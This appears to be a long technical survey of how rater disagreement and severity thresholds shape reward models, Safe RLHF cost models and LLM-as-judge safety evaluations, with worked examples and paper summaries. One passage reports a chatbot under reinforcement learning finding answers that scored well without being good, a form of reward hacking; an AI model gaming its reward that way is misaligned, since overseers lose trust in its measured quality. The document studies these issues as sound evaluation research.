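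In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each answer has one true value, which each rater perceives with some personal bias. The model also assumes that the difference between a rater's biases for two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a shared value, and a close vote can only mean that the two answers are about equally good.

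Comparisons in preference datasets are also very sparse. An answer may appear in only one, whereas in a public chatbot ranking that Sun and colleagues use as a contrast, 130 models averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. The reward model still works because it predicts scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar answers. A mistaken majority label therefore also affects the scores of answers that nobody rated.

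Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and that an ordinary yes/no classifier can do this. Correct ranking is enough for a system that writes several answers and shows the highest-scoring one, but not for training with a penalty, because the formula above depends on the gaps between scores.

### Margins and ordinal answers

Neither a hard label nor a vote share records how much worse the losing answer was. Ten raters might all find B slightly more harmful than A, or six might find it far more harmful while four see it the other way round. A margin loss adds the size of the difference by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

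−log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

A team with severity scores could set m to half the difference in severity. The pair at 1.6 and 1.9 would have a margin of 0.15, and the pair at 0.4 and 3.8 a margin of 1.7. If both reward gaps are currently 1, training pushes the second pair apart more than twice as hard. With hard labels, both gaps can still grow without limit. With a vote share t as the label, the loss is lowest when the gap is m + ln(t/(1 − t)), so a 6–4 split with a margin of 1.7 gives a gap of 2.1. This gap combines how many raters preferred A with how much they preferred it, and nobody can recover the two from the reward alone.

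Ordinal training keeps the strength of each rater's preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons in which raters could call two answers tied, or one of them slightly or significantly better. It matches each rating to a range of differences between the two answers' rewards: below 0.5 in either direction for a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference, and 1.5 or more for a significant one. The reward model predicts a bell curve of these differences, and the area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who choose that rating.

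For example, a curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 predicts that 31% of raters will find A significantly better, 38% will find it slightly better, 24% will call a tie, and about 7% will prefer B. Training compares these shares with the actual replies, so it no longer treats a strong split among raters the same as a general tie.

### How Safe RLHF uses the safe/harmful label

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank answers by harm without indicating which are harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a binary label to set a zero point between harmful and harmless answers.

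Their method needs two kinds of judgment, and its companion dataset, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), contains both. Crowd workers first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place safe answers above harmful ones, so the binary label determined the order of any pair with one safe and one harmful answer.

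In the larger version of the dataset, which averages 3.34 annotations per answer, raters agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe or harmful, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement on the second question. Some of the agreement on rankings probably comes from the rule about mixed pairs, so agreement may be even lower when both answers have the same label. The rankings contain information that the labels lack, but they are noisy.

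Dai and colleagues trained one model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate "cost model" on the harm judgments. For a pair in which answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where C is an answer's cost and s is +1 if its label is "harmful" and −1 if it is "safe". The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two treat each answer as if raters had compared it with an imaginary answer exactly on the line between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. They push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

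Training then uses the zero point to limit cost. The chatbot learns to maximise helpfulness while keeping its average cost, plus an adjustable constant d, at or below zero. A multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against helpfulness. It rises while the chatbot exceeds the limit and falls once the chatbot meets it.

Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead, which is a much weaker requirement. If the four answers from the start of this section had costs of −3.0, −1.0, −0.6 and 2.5, their average would be about −0.5, and the chatbot would satisfy the limit even though one answer in four was gravely harmful.

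Over three rounds of training, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowd workers judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. Researchers added new adversarial prompts after the first round, so the improvement in harmlessness can't be attributed to the cost model alone. A narrower test supports keeping the rankings. Harmlessness improved much less when the team used the output of a plain safe/harmful classifier as the cost, although GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers in that test.

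### What moving the severity cut would change

With a cut at 2, the answer at 1.9 is labeled safe, and training pushes its cost below zero. Moving the cut to 1.8 changes only that label. The rankings still put the four answers in the same order, but zero now has to lie between the costs of the answers at 1.6 and 1.9, so the other costs tend to rise too. If each rose by 0.8, the average would go from −0.5 to about 0.3. The answers would then break the limit, λ would rise, and training would give up more helpfulness to reduce harm.

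The dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time. The cost model uses the same label, +1, for all three levels.

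When Ji and colleagues compared costs with safety grades from human raters, a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the raters' instructions put the line between unsafe and safe. If a team relabeled grade 3 as safe, the costs would fall and the chatbot could give more of those mildly harmful answers without breaking the limit. But the dataset's severity levels may be too unreliable for a fine adjustment at the bottom of the scale. A classifier trained on them found only 47% of answers with minor harm, compared with 85% of those with moderate harm.

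Changing the constant d is easier than relabeling, but it lowers the required average cost without changing which answers have positive costs. The chatbot may therefore meet the requirement by becoming more cautious with answers that were already safe. A team with several labels per answer could also replace s with vote shares. An answer that one rater in three called harmful would then have a cost near −0.7, instead of a cost pushed as low as that of an answer nobody objected to.

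Later methods mostly change how the limit works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the chatbot meets the limit, but still counts an answer as harmful when its cost is above zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. That could catch the gravely harmful answer in the example above, but it wouldn't help if the original label had put an answer on the wrong side of zero.

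### Hidden context and Borda count

Raters may disagree because of differences that are missing from the reward model's input, such as their income, their religion or how they read the instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. Its example is a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

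The same can happen with harm. Suppose seven of ten raters give answer A a severity of 0 and answer B a 1, while the other three give A a 4 and B a 0. A has the higher mean severity, 1.2 versus 0.7. But seven raters prefer A, so Bradley–Terry gives A a reward ln(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. Soft labels don't help, because they record how many raters preferred A but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

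They also prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by averaging the shares of voters who prefer it to each of the other options. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each other answer | Average |
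|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

A reward model trained on these shares ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. One trained on majority labels ranks A first, because A wins both of its comparisons. The choice between hard and soft labels can therefore change which answer the chatbot learns to give. For harm, there is a good case for B, since no rater ranks it last and two of the five rank A last.

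Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If A's three supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first with 60%. Raters who know how a company uses their answers could exploit this, although a few people would have little influence in a large dataset.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other gives probabilities for a fixed set of scores. They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models received no information about which criterion the raters had used. The mixture was revealed by a drop in the share of score variation that the text explained. For the mean-and-variance model, that share was 0.53 on the combined data, compared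 with 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data.

The researchers then collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
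| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score each answer at the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. Predicting a distribution made the results worse unless the researchers used its lower end. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them, so the table doesn't show how often a chatbot would give harmful answers.

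### Why people disagree about which answer is better

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in two general preference datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each of 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has three to five raters for each of 12,000 pairs, and its raters scored the two answers separately. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which they expressed only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes.

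| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Most of the disagreements are unrelated to harm. One of the safety cases is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one answer lists some and the other says physical discipline isn't acceptable. The HelpSteer2 sample had no safety disagreements, so results from that dataset are weak evidence about harm judgments.

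Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give similar scores to the two responses in a pair when raters disagree about which is better. On 500 pairs from each dataset, they used small score gaps to identify the pairs on which raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. Their Bradley–Terry models and models trained on individual scores had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority vote made little difference. Two larger public reward models had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

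An AUC below 0.5 would mean that disputed pairs have larger gaps than others, but most of these values are close enough to 0.5 to be due to chance. Only about 11% of MultiPref pairs have such strong disagreement, or roughly 55 in a test of 500, and with so few, the AUC of a guessing model typically varies by about 0.04. The failure is also partly due to Bradley–Terry itself, because a gap near zero can mean either that half the raters strongly prefer each answer or that nobody sees any difference.

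The mean-and-variance model with ordinal training identified the preferred answer as accurately as Bradley–Terry did. Its AUCs for detecting disputed pairs were 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicts the share of raters who give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models detect some disagreement, but they would miss many disputed pairs and flag many undisputed ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed pairs from training or treating them separately, but they did not train a chatbot to see whether that helps.

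### Newer distributional reward models

Fang and colleagues point out that when a model predicts a mean and variance from comparisons, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, so the size of a predicted spread has no fixed meaning. To fix this, they add two yes/no labels per answer, one for whether its quality reaches a lower threshold and one for a higher threshold.

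If raters' severity judgments of an answer follow a bell curve, the shares of raters at or above two thresholds are enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation. Suppose 84% of raters give one answer a severity of at least 1 and 50% give it at least 2. The mean is then 2, and the standard deviation is 1 because the lower threshold is one standard deviation below the mean. If the shares for another answer are 69% and 50%, its mean is also 2 but its standard deviation is 2. A single threshold at 2 would give 50% for both answers. A team with graded harm ratings could therefore preserve much more information by storing labels for two thresholds instead of one.

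Fang and colleagues didn't have such labels from people, so they generated them with another reward model or with language models. The predicted spread may partly reflect what those models treated as typical. The extra labels also give the new method an advantage, because the reward models it was compared with didn't have them. Trained on MultiPref, the new method ranked 78% to 82% of pairs correctly on one benchmark, compared with 72% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels. On another benchmark, Bradley–Terry scored 59%, higher than at least two of the three versions of the new method.

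A bell curve has only one peak, so it also can't represent ratings that split into two groups, as they did for item C earlier. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict several peaks, and it does so more often for answers with polarised ratings.

Halpern and colleagues use several reward models instead of one distribution. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer A. They prove that a fairly small set of models can come close to this on average across pairs, without information about who the raters are. In their tests, the sets matched vote shares better than the best possible single model that always picks a winner. This is a weak baseline, because such a model has to treat a 6–4 split as 10–0, while a Bradley–Terry model can express 60%.

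Each of their reward models would train its own chatbot, and one option is to pick a chatbot at random for each request. This works better for requests for poems than for requests that could lead to harm. If a tenth of the weight went to reward models that are lenient toward dangerous instructions, about a tenth of requests would go to chatbots trained to be equally lenient. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove the reward models that differ most from the population, but this could also remove those representing a minority with good reason to object. They suggest a shared standard may be reasonable for safety, but the disagreements in chatbot safety ratings described earlier make that doubtful for many kinds of harm.

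A developer who trains a single chatbot has to reduce each distribution to one number. The mean lets strong approval from some raters offset strong objections from others. The 10th percentile gives most influence to the tenth of raters who like the answer least, much as a low agreement threshold does when items are labeled. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods designed to respect diverse preferences can still select one target from several acceptable answers.

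### Whether the gains reach the trained system

Fang and colleagues trained a chatbot, a Llama model with one billion parameters. Soft and hard labels gave similar results when the reward model only had to pick the best of several answers. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with hard labels soon got worse, because it found answers that scored well without being good. Soft labels worked better, and the new method worked best. Scoring answers below their predicted mean also improved selection. But the results were scored by another reward model, which gave a single score for general quality, so they don't show that the chatbot became less harmful or served a wider range of people.

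In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 chatbot answers on a five-point scale. The researchers prepared these ratings in different ways and used each version to train seven language models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers.

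| Training data | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, binary scale without "neutral" | −0.198 |
| Mean rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than majority voting. But keeping all ratings also gives about three times as many training examples as keeping one per answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving disagreement. Full agreement was rare, so the version that required it must have been far smaller than the rest. The binary version also dropped every "neutral" rating.

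The mean is a fairer comparison with the majority vote, since both reduce an answer's ratings to one value. It achieved almost the same reduction as keeping all the ratings, although it discards the disagreement. Most of the benefit may therefore come from using the whole scale, or from avoiding the majority vote, since about three people choosing among five options will often have no majority. To test whether disagreement itself helps, researchers would have to train on two sets with equal numbers of examples and the same average ratings, and keep the spread of ratings in only one.

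## Thresholds in safety evaluations and automated judging

To test whether training has made a chatbot safer, a laboratory grades its answers to a fixed set of prompts. The main result is usually the violation rate, the share of answers graded at or above a severity threshold. Evaluators often replace the human graders with an automated judge, a language model that rates the answers. The violation rate then depends on the threshold, the judge, and the human labels used to check the judge.

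### How two systems can swap places

Suppose two chatbots answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each answer's severity is the median of a panel's ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The last two columns show the violation rate if the evaluator sets the threshold at each severity level.

| Severity | Chatbot 1, answers | Chatbot 2, answers | Chatbot 1, violation rate | Chatbot 2, violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
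| 0 | 850 | 940 | – | – |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

With a threshold at 2, chatbot 1 has almost twice as many violations as chatbot 2, but with a threshold at 3, chatbot 2 has four times as many as chatbot 1. A company that picks the threshold after seeing the results can therefore make either chatbot look safer, so it should set the threshold before the test.

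The mean severity is 0.25 for chatbot 1 and 0.18 for chatbot 2. It favours chatbot 2 because it treats four answers of severity 1 as equal to one of severity 4. The invented penalties from the section on choosing the line (1 for severity 2, 5 for severity 3 and 25 for severity 4) reverse the ranking, with averages of 0.15 for chatbot 1 and 0.71 for chatbot 2.

If one chatbot has a lower violation rate than another at every threshold, it ranks as safer no matter which threshold the evaluator picks or how violations are penalized, as long as penalties rise with severity. An evaluator can check this by comparing the rates at each threshold, as in the table. If the order changes between thresholds, somebody has to decide how many mild violations are as bad as one severe one.

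High thresholds also require larger tests. A chatbot that gives a severity-4 answer to one in 1,000 prompts on average would give none in 82% of 200-prompt tests. A reported rate of zero for severe harm therefore means little without the number of prompts.

### Scoring against individuals

Evaluators use violation rates to measure chatbots, but they also have to measure the classifiers and judges that do the grading. The standard method is to compare their verdicts with the majority label. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that this overstates performance, because the verdicts also affect people who disagree with the majority.

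"The Disagreement Deconvolution" estimates how often raters contradict themselves, to separate their stable opinions from noise. It then scores a classifier against each rater's stable opinion instead of one label per item. On a comment toxicity task, this lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73.

Suppose 30% of raters call a comment harmful, and raters contradict their own stable opinion 10% of the time. The share q whose stable opinion is "harmful" then satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.3, so q is 25%. A classifier that labels the comment "safe" is 100% accurate against the majority label. Scoring it against individual raters' answers lowers its accuracy to 70%, and removing the noise from those answers, so that it is scored against stable opinions, raises its accuracy to 75%.

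As with the disputed HateXplain posts, the lower score doesn't mean that a better classifier is available. An evaluator should compare the score with the highest one possible when each item gets a single verdict, here 75%, and attribute only the difference to the classifier.

Later researchers question the assumption that each person has one stable answer. A rater may find two answers equally reasonable and pick one only because the form requires a choice.

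### One answer or every reasonable answer

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. Most rating forms use forced choice, which requires raters to select exactly one answer. Raters can instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set". The researchers tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. In the largest gap they found, judges selected by the standard method of comparing forced-choice answers performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

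Suppose ten people rate a comment. Three think only "toxic" is reasonable, three think only "not toxic" is, and four would accept either.

| Rating method | Share for "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, undecided raters pick "not toxic" | 30% |
| Forced choice, undecided raters pick "toxic" | 70% |
| Response sets | 70% |

If undecided people tend to choose "not toxic" and undecided language models tend to choose "toxic", a judge with the same views as the human panel will give the opposite label from the panel. A judge that finds only "not toxic" reasonable will match the panel's majority, even though seven of the ten people would have accepted "toxic".

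Forced-choice data can't reveal the problem, because the same 30% would appear if three people accepted only "toxic" and the other seven accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody ever makes a careless mistake, response sets can be recovered from forced-choice answers only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each rater has just one reasonable answer for each item.

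To turn response sets into decisions, they apply their agreement threshold τ, so an item counts as toxic if at least that share of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. In the example, the comment is toxic with τ at 0.5 and not toxic with τ at 0.8. The researchers then compare the judge's decisions with the human panel's in two ways:

- **Decision consistency** is the share of items on which both decisions are the same.
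- **Prevalence bias** is the difference between the share of items that the judge counts as toxic and the share that the humans do.

A judge can do well on prevalence bias and badly on decision consistency. If people find ten of a chatbot's 100 answers toxic and the judge finds ten different ones toxic, its prevalence bias is zero but its decision consistency is only 80%. Such a judge would give an accurate violation rate for that chatbot but be useless as a filter.

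The threshold means something different when raters can mark several answers. A τ of 0.5 requires half of the raters to prefer "toxic" under forced choice, but only requires half to find "toxic" acceptable under response sets, so the share of toxic items is never lower with response sets and is usually higher. Guerdan and colleagues describe forced choice as underestimating toxicity, which is correct if the evaluator wants to count everything that raters could reasonably call toxic. An evaluator who wants to count only items for which raters prefer the answer "toxic" could say that response sets overestimate it.

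### How many ratings a judge's test set needs

The first version of the paper includes simulations in which the researchers knew what the whole population of raters thought. Using one rating per item instead of the whole population's ratings changed the decision on 30% of items. That figure depends on how contested the simulated items are. If the share of people calling an item harmful were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, one random rating would contradict the majority on 25% of items. Real datasets usually have many more clear cases, so using a single rating should change fewer decisions there.

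Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else the researchers varied. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three on an ambiguous one, so a clear task saved money. For a harm evaluation, specifying the task could mean telling raters whose harm to consider and whether to judge the answer alone or with the prompt.

Careless errors by raters affected the choice of judge less than might be expected. Because the errors are only in the human ratings, they tend to lower every judge's score without changing the ranking much. They had a larger effect on estimates of how common toxicity is, particularly when raters made more mistakes in one direction than in the other. An evaluator who only wants to pick the best of five judges can therefore tolerate noisier ratings than one who wants to publish a violation rate.

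### A case study that rests on an assumption

The first version also has a case study that compares five older language models as judges of Civil Comments, treating the comments as if a chatbot had written them. The raters of Civil Comments had to choose one answer, so their response sets are unknown. Guerdan and colleagues replaced the missing information with a sensitivity parameter, β, which is the probability that a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

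If four of ten raters call a comment toxic and β is 0.2, the assumed share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The comment then exceeds a τ of 0.5, although most raters chose another answer.

The table gives the decision consistency of the judge that most often matched the human majority, the usual criterion for choosing a judge, and of the judge with the highest consistency.

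| Assumed β | Judge picked by agreement with the majority | Most consistent judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.61 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.61 |
| 0.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.66 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.66 |
| 0.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.68 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.68 |
| 0.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.55 | Mistral Small, 0.84 |
| 0.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.42 | Mistral Small, 1.00 |

The usual method selects the most consistent judge until β reaches 0.3. At that point, the judge it selects is about 34% less consistent than the best one, and at 0.4 it is 58% less consistent. Alternatives can fail too. When β is 0, comparing the shares of raters who accept each answer selects Mistral Small, whose consistency is only 0.06.

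Mistral Small's consistency rises from 0.06 to 1.00 as β rises from 0 to 0.4. A judge that called nearly every comment toxic would show the same pattern, because a higher β turns more of the human labels toxic. If that is the explanation, Mistral Small wins because a higher assumed β makes more of the human labels match its own, not because it judges individual comments well.

The evidence that β is as high as 0.3 is also weak. The researchers estimated β at 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, which they describe as the two language models closest to the human ratings. Their estimates for the other three models were between 0.04 and 0.11. None of these estimates is for people, and the researchers' main argument is that people and language models resolve such choices differently.

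Raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. This effect is surprisingly large because, with τ at 0.5, the change only lowers the share of toxic votes a comment needs from 50% to about 47%, and no panel of ten or fewer raters can have a share between those two values. Exact ties may explain the doubling, since so many comments in the dataset have four raters.

The case study shows how sensitive the choice of judge could be, but measuring the actual sensitivity requires real response sets, which would be cheap to collect for a few hundred items. When a team has only forced-choice answers, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distributions of human and judge answers with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, instead of counting matches with the majority.

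### What a judge inherits from binary labels

A judge trained on binary labels learns the severity threshold used to create them. A judge that gives graded scores can also inherit that threshold if its developers use binary labels to choose its cutoff. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100. A cutoff of 35 might best match human labels with a severity threshold of 2, while a cutoff of 60 might best match labels with a threshold of 3. The same scores would then produce different violation rates. Test sets already use different thresholds, as Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes revealed, so two judges with quite different standards can both be described as having "90% agreement with human labels".

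Binary labels also don't show how severe the harms a judge misses are. Chatbot 2 in the first table gave 50 answers of severity 2 or more. One judge might miss the ten at severity 2, and another might miss ten of the 25 at severity 4. If the threshold for a violation is severity 2, both judges find 80% of the violations, but the second is much more dangerous to rely on.

Evaluators can find this difference by reporting detection at more than one severity. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Reporting only the 78% would have hidden that most of the misses were less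 urgent. Both figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harms that both systems missed.

### When agreement hides a judge's bias

A judge can label as many items harmful as humans do and still flag the wrong ones. Yue found that language models often label news comments toxic because they contain the word "you". Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without a "you" and 51% of those with at least four second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku also labeled a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic when it was addressed to "you", but not when the same sentence used "they".

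The bias remained when Yue moved the cutoff so that Haiku flagged the same number of comments as the crowd. Because people address each other more in long exchanges, Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising by 0.23 percentage points per reply as threads get deeper. In the crowd's labels for the same comments, it fell by 0.16 points. Choosing a judge by overall agreement with the crowd would have favored Haiku (a kappa of 0.31) over Gemma 3 (0.26), even though Gemma 3's labels correctly showed a fall.

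The same could happen when a judge compares two chatbots, if the judge mistakes one chatbot's writing style for harm. The word "you" may not be the cause there, because Haiku did not over-flag it in conversations between people and chatbots. Checking the judge's false positives separately for each chatbot would detect such a bias, but a single agreement figure for all answers could miss it.

A random sample of human labels can correct the judge's violation rate. Suppose a judge flags 6.0% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 1,000 of them and flag 3.5%, while the judge flagged 5.8% of the same 1,000. The judge was 2.3 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all the answers is 3.7%. Yue developed a more efficient version that uses the judge's scores to decide which comments people should label. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false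 trend. The correction removes the judge's bias relative to the human labels, but it can't correct the severity threshold used to make those labels.

### Panels of judges and repeated runs

Some evaluators use several language models as judges instead of one. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 AI answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. An answer counts as "Critical" if the median score for any kind of harm is 0.4 or more. The rates of critical answers on the three sets of questions were 13.4%, 9.0% and 2.9%.

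The judges' instructions label scores up to 0.5 "Acceptable", so a score of 0.45, which is acceptable under those instructions, could still contribute to an answer being classified as "Critical". The protocol for human raters puts the boundary at 0.4, so people and models use different labels for scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Recomputing the rates with a cutoff just above 0.5 would show how much this mismatch affects them.

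Labeling an answer a violation when any one kind of harm reaches the cutoff also raises the violation rate. If an acceptable answer had a 2% chance of reaching the cutoff by mistake on each of seven independent scales, it would have a 13% chance of being labeled a violation. The kinds of harm are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but adding a category can never lower the violation rate.

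Taking the median protects the result from one unusual judge. Gemma 3, for example, gave social harm scores that averaged about twice the panel's mean. But the median can't correct a bias that most judges share, and all seven models in Yue's study over-flagged the word "you". One of the five medical judges had written the answers being scored.

A judge's verdict on the same text can also change from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models' repeated scores varied considerably. This variation matters most near the threshold. If a judge's scores for an answer average 52 with a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 50, the judge will label the answer safe in about one run in three. Newer models can be more consistent. When Yue had Haiku label the same comments again, only 2.4% of its verdicts changed. Even that much change could matter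 in a test where 1% of answers are violations, so evaluators should run the judge several times and report how much the measured violation rate varies.

Evaluators should also compare a judge with human performance rather than with perfect agreement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) made this comparison for research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team selected the 92 pairs in the final test for high agreement, using only preferences that researchers had called strong. Human researchers still agreed with the labels only an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. A harm evaluation built this way would test clear cases fairly, but it would leave out the borderline answers whose labels depend most on the threshold.

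### Current guidance

In November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, its recommendations for designing, running and reporting such tests. The paper defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. But it also sums up the purpose as a yes/no question, whether the model did "the right thing" for a given input.

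A test can serve both purposes only if graders record severity separately from the verdict. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the right dose of a drug. An answer that is slightly too high and one that is ten times too high are both wrong, and a pass rate counts them equally. Anthropic also acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. As Chatbots 1 and 2 show, the choice of threshold can decide which of two models is called safer.

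Anthropic's developer documentation recommends having a language-model grader answer only "correct" or "incorrect", or give a score from 1 to 5. A score is better for judging harm, because evaluators can apply several thresholds to it afterwards. The documentation also recommends letting the grader reason before it decides, then discarding the reasoning. Evaluators who want to audit the grader should keep the reasoning, since it may show how the grader interpreted an ambiguous answer.

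*What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is Anthropic's advice to applicants for a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic asks them to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure both harm and overrefusal (refusing requests that the model should have answered). If an evaluation measured only harm, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect violation rate of zero.

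Moving the cut changes both the violation rate and the number of false refusals. Suppose that answering 100 of 1,000 prompts would produce responses of severity 1. With a cut at 1, a chatbot that answers all 100 has a violation rate of at least 10%, and refusing them is correct. With a cut at 2, none of those answers is a violation, and a chatbot that refuses all 100 prompts has made 100 false refusals.

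### What a report should disclose

To interpret a violation rate, a reader needs to know the rating scale, the number of raters per item, the rule for combining their ratings, the threshold for counting an item as a violation, and the results at other thresholds. The table gives an example for chatbot 1.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 4, with a written definition and an example answer for each level |
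| Raters per item | Five trained raters, each choosing one level |
| Aggregation rule | Median of the five ratings |
| Cut | Violation at severity 2 or more, fixed before the test |
| Results at other cuts | 15.0% at 1, 9.0% at 2, 1.0% at 3, 0.1% at 4 |

The description of the scale should include the exact question, because "how harmful is this to you?" and "how harmful is this to others?" get different answers. Readers need the number of raters to estimate how many labels near the cut are probably wrong, since a small panel often misses a narrow majority. That number should be given for each item, because an average can hide many items with only one rating. The description of the aggregation rule should cover what happens to ties and whether one harmful category is enough to fail an answer.

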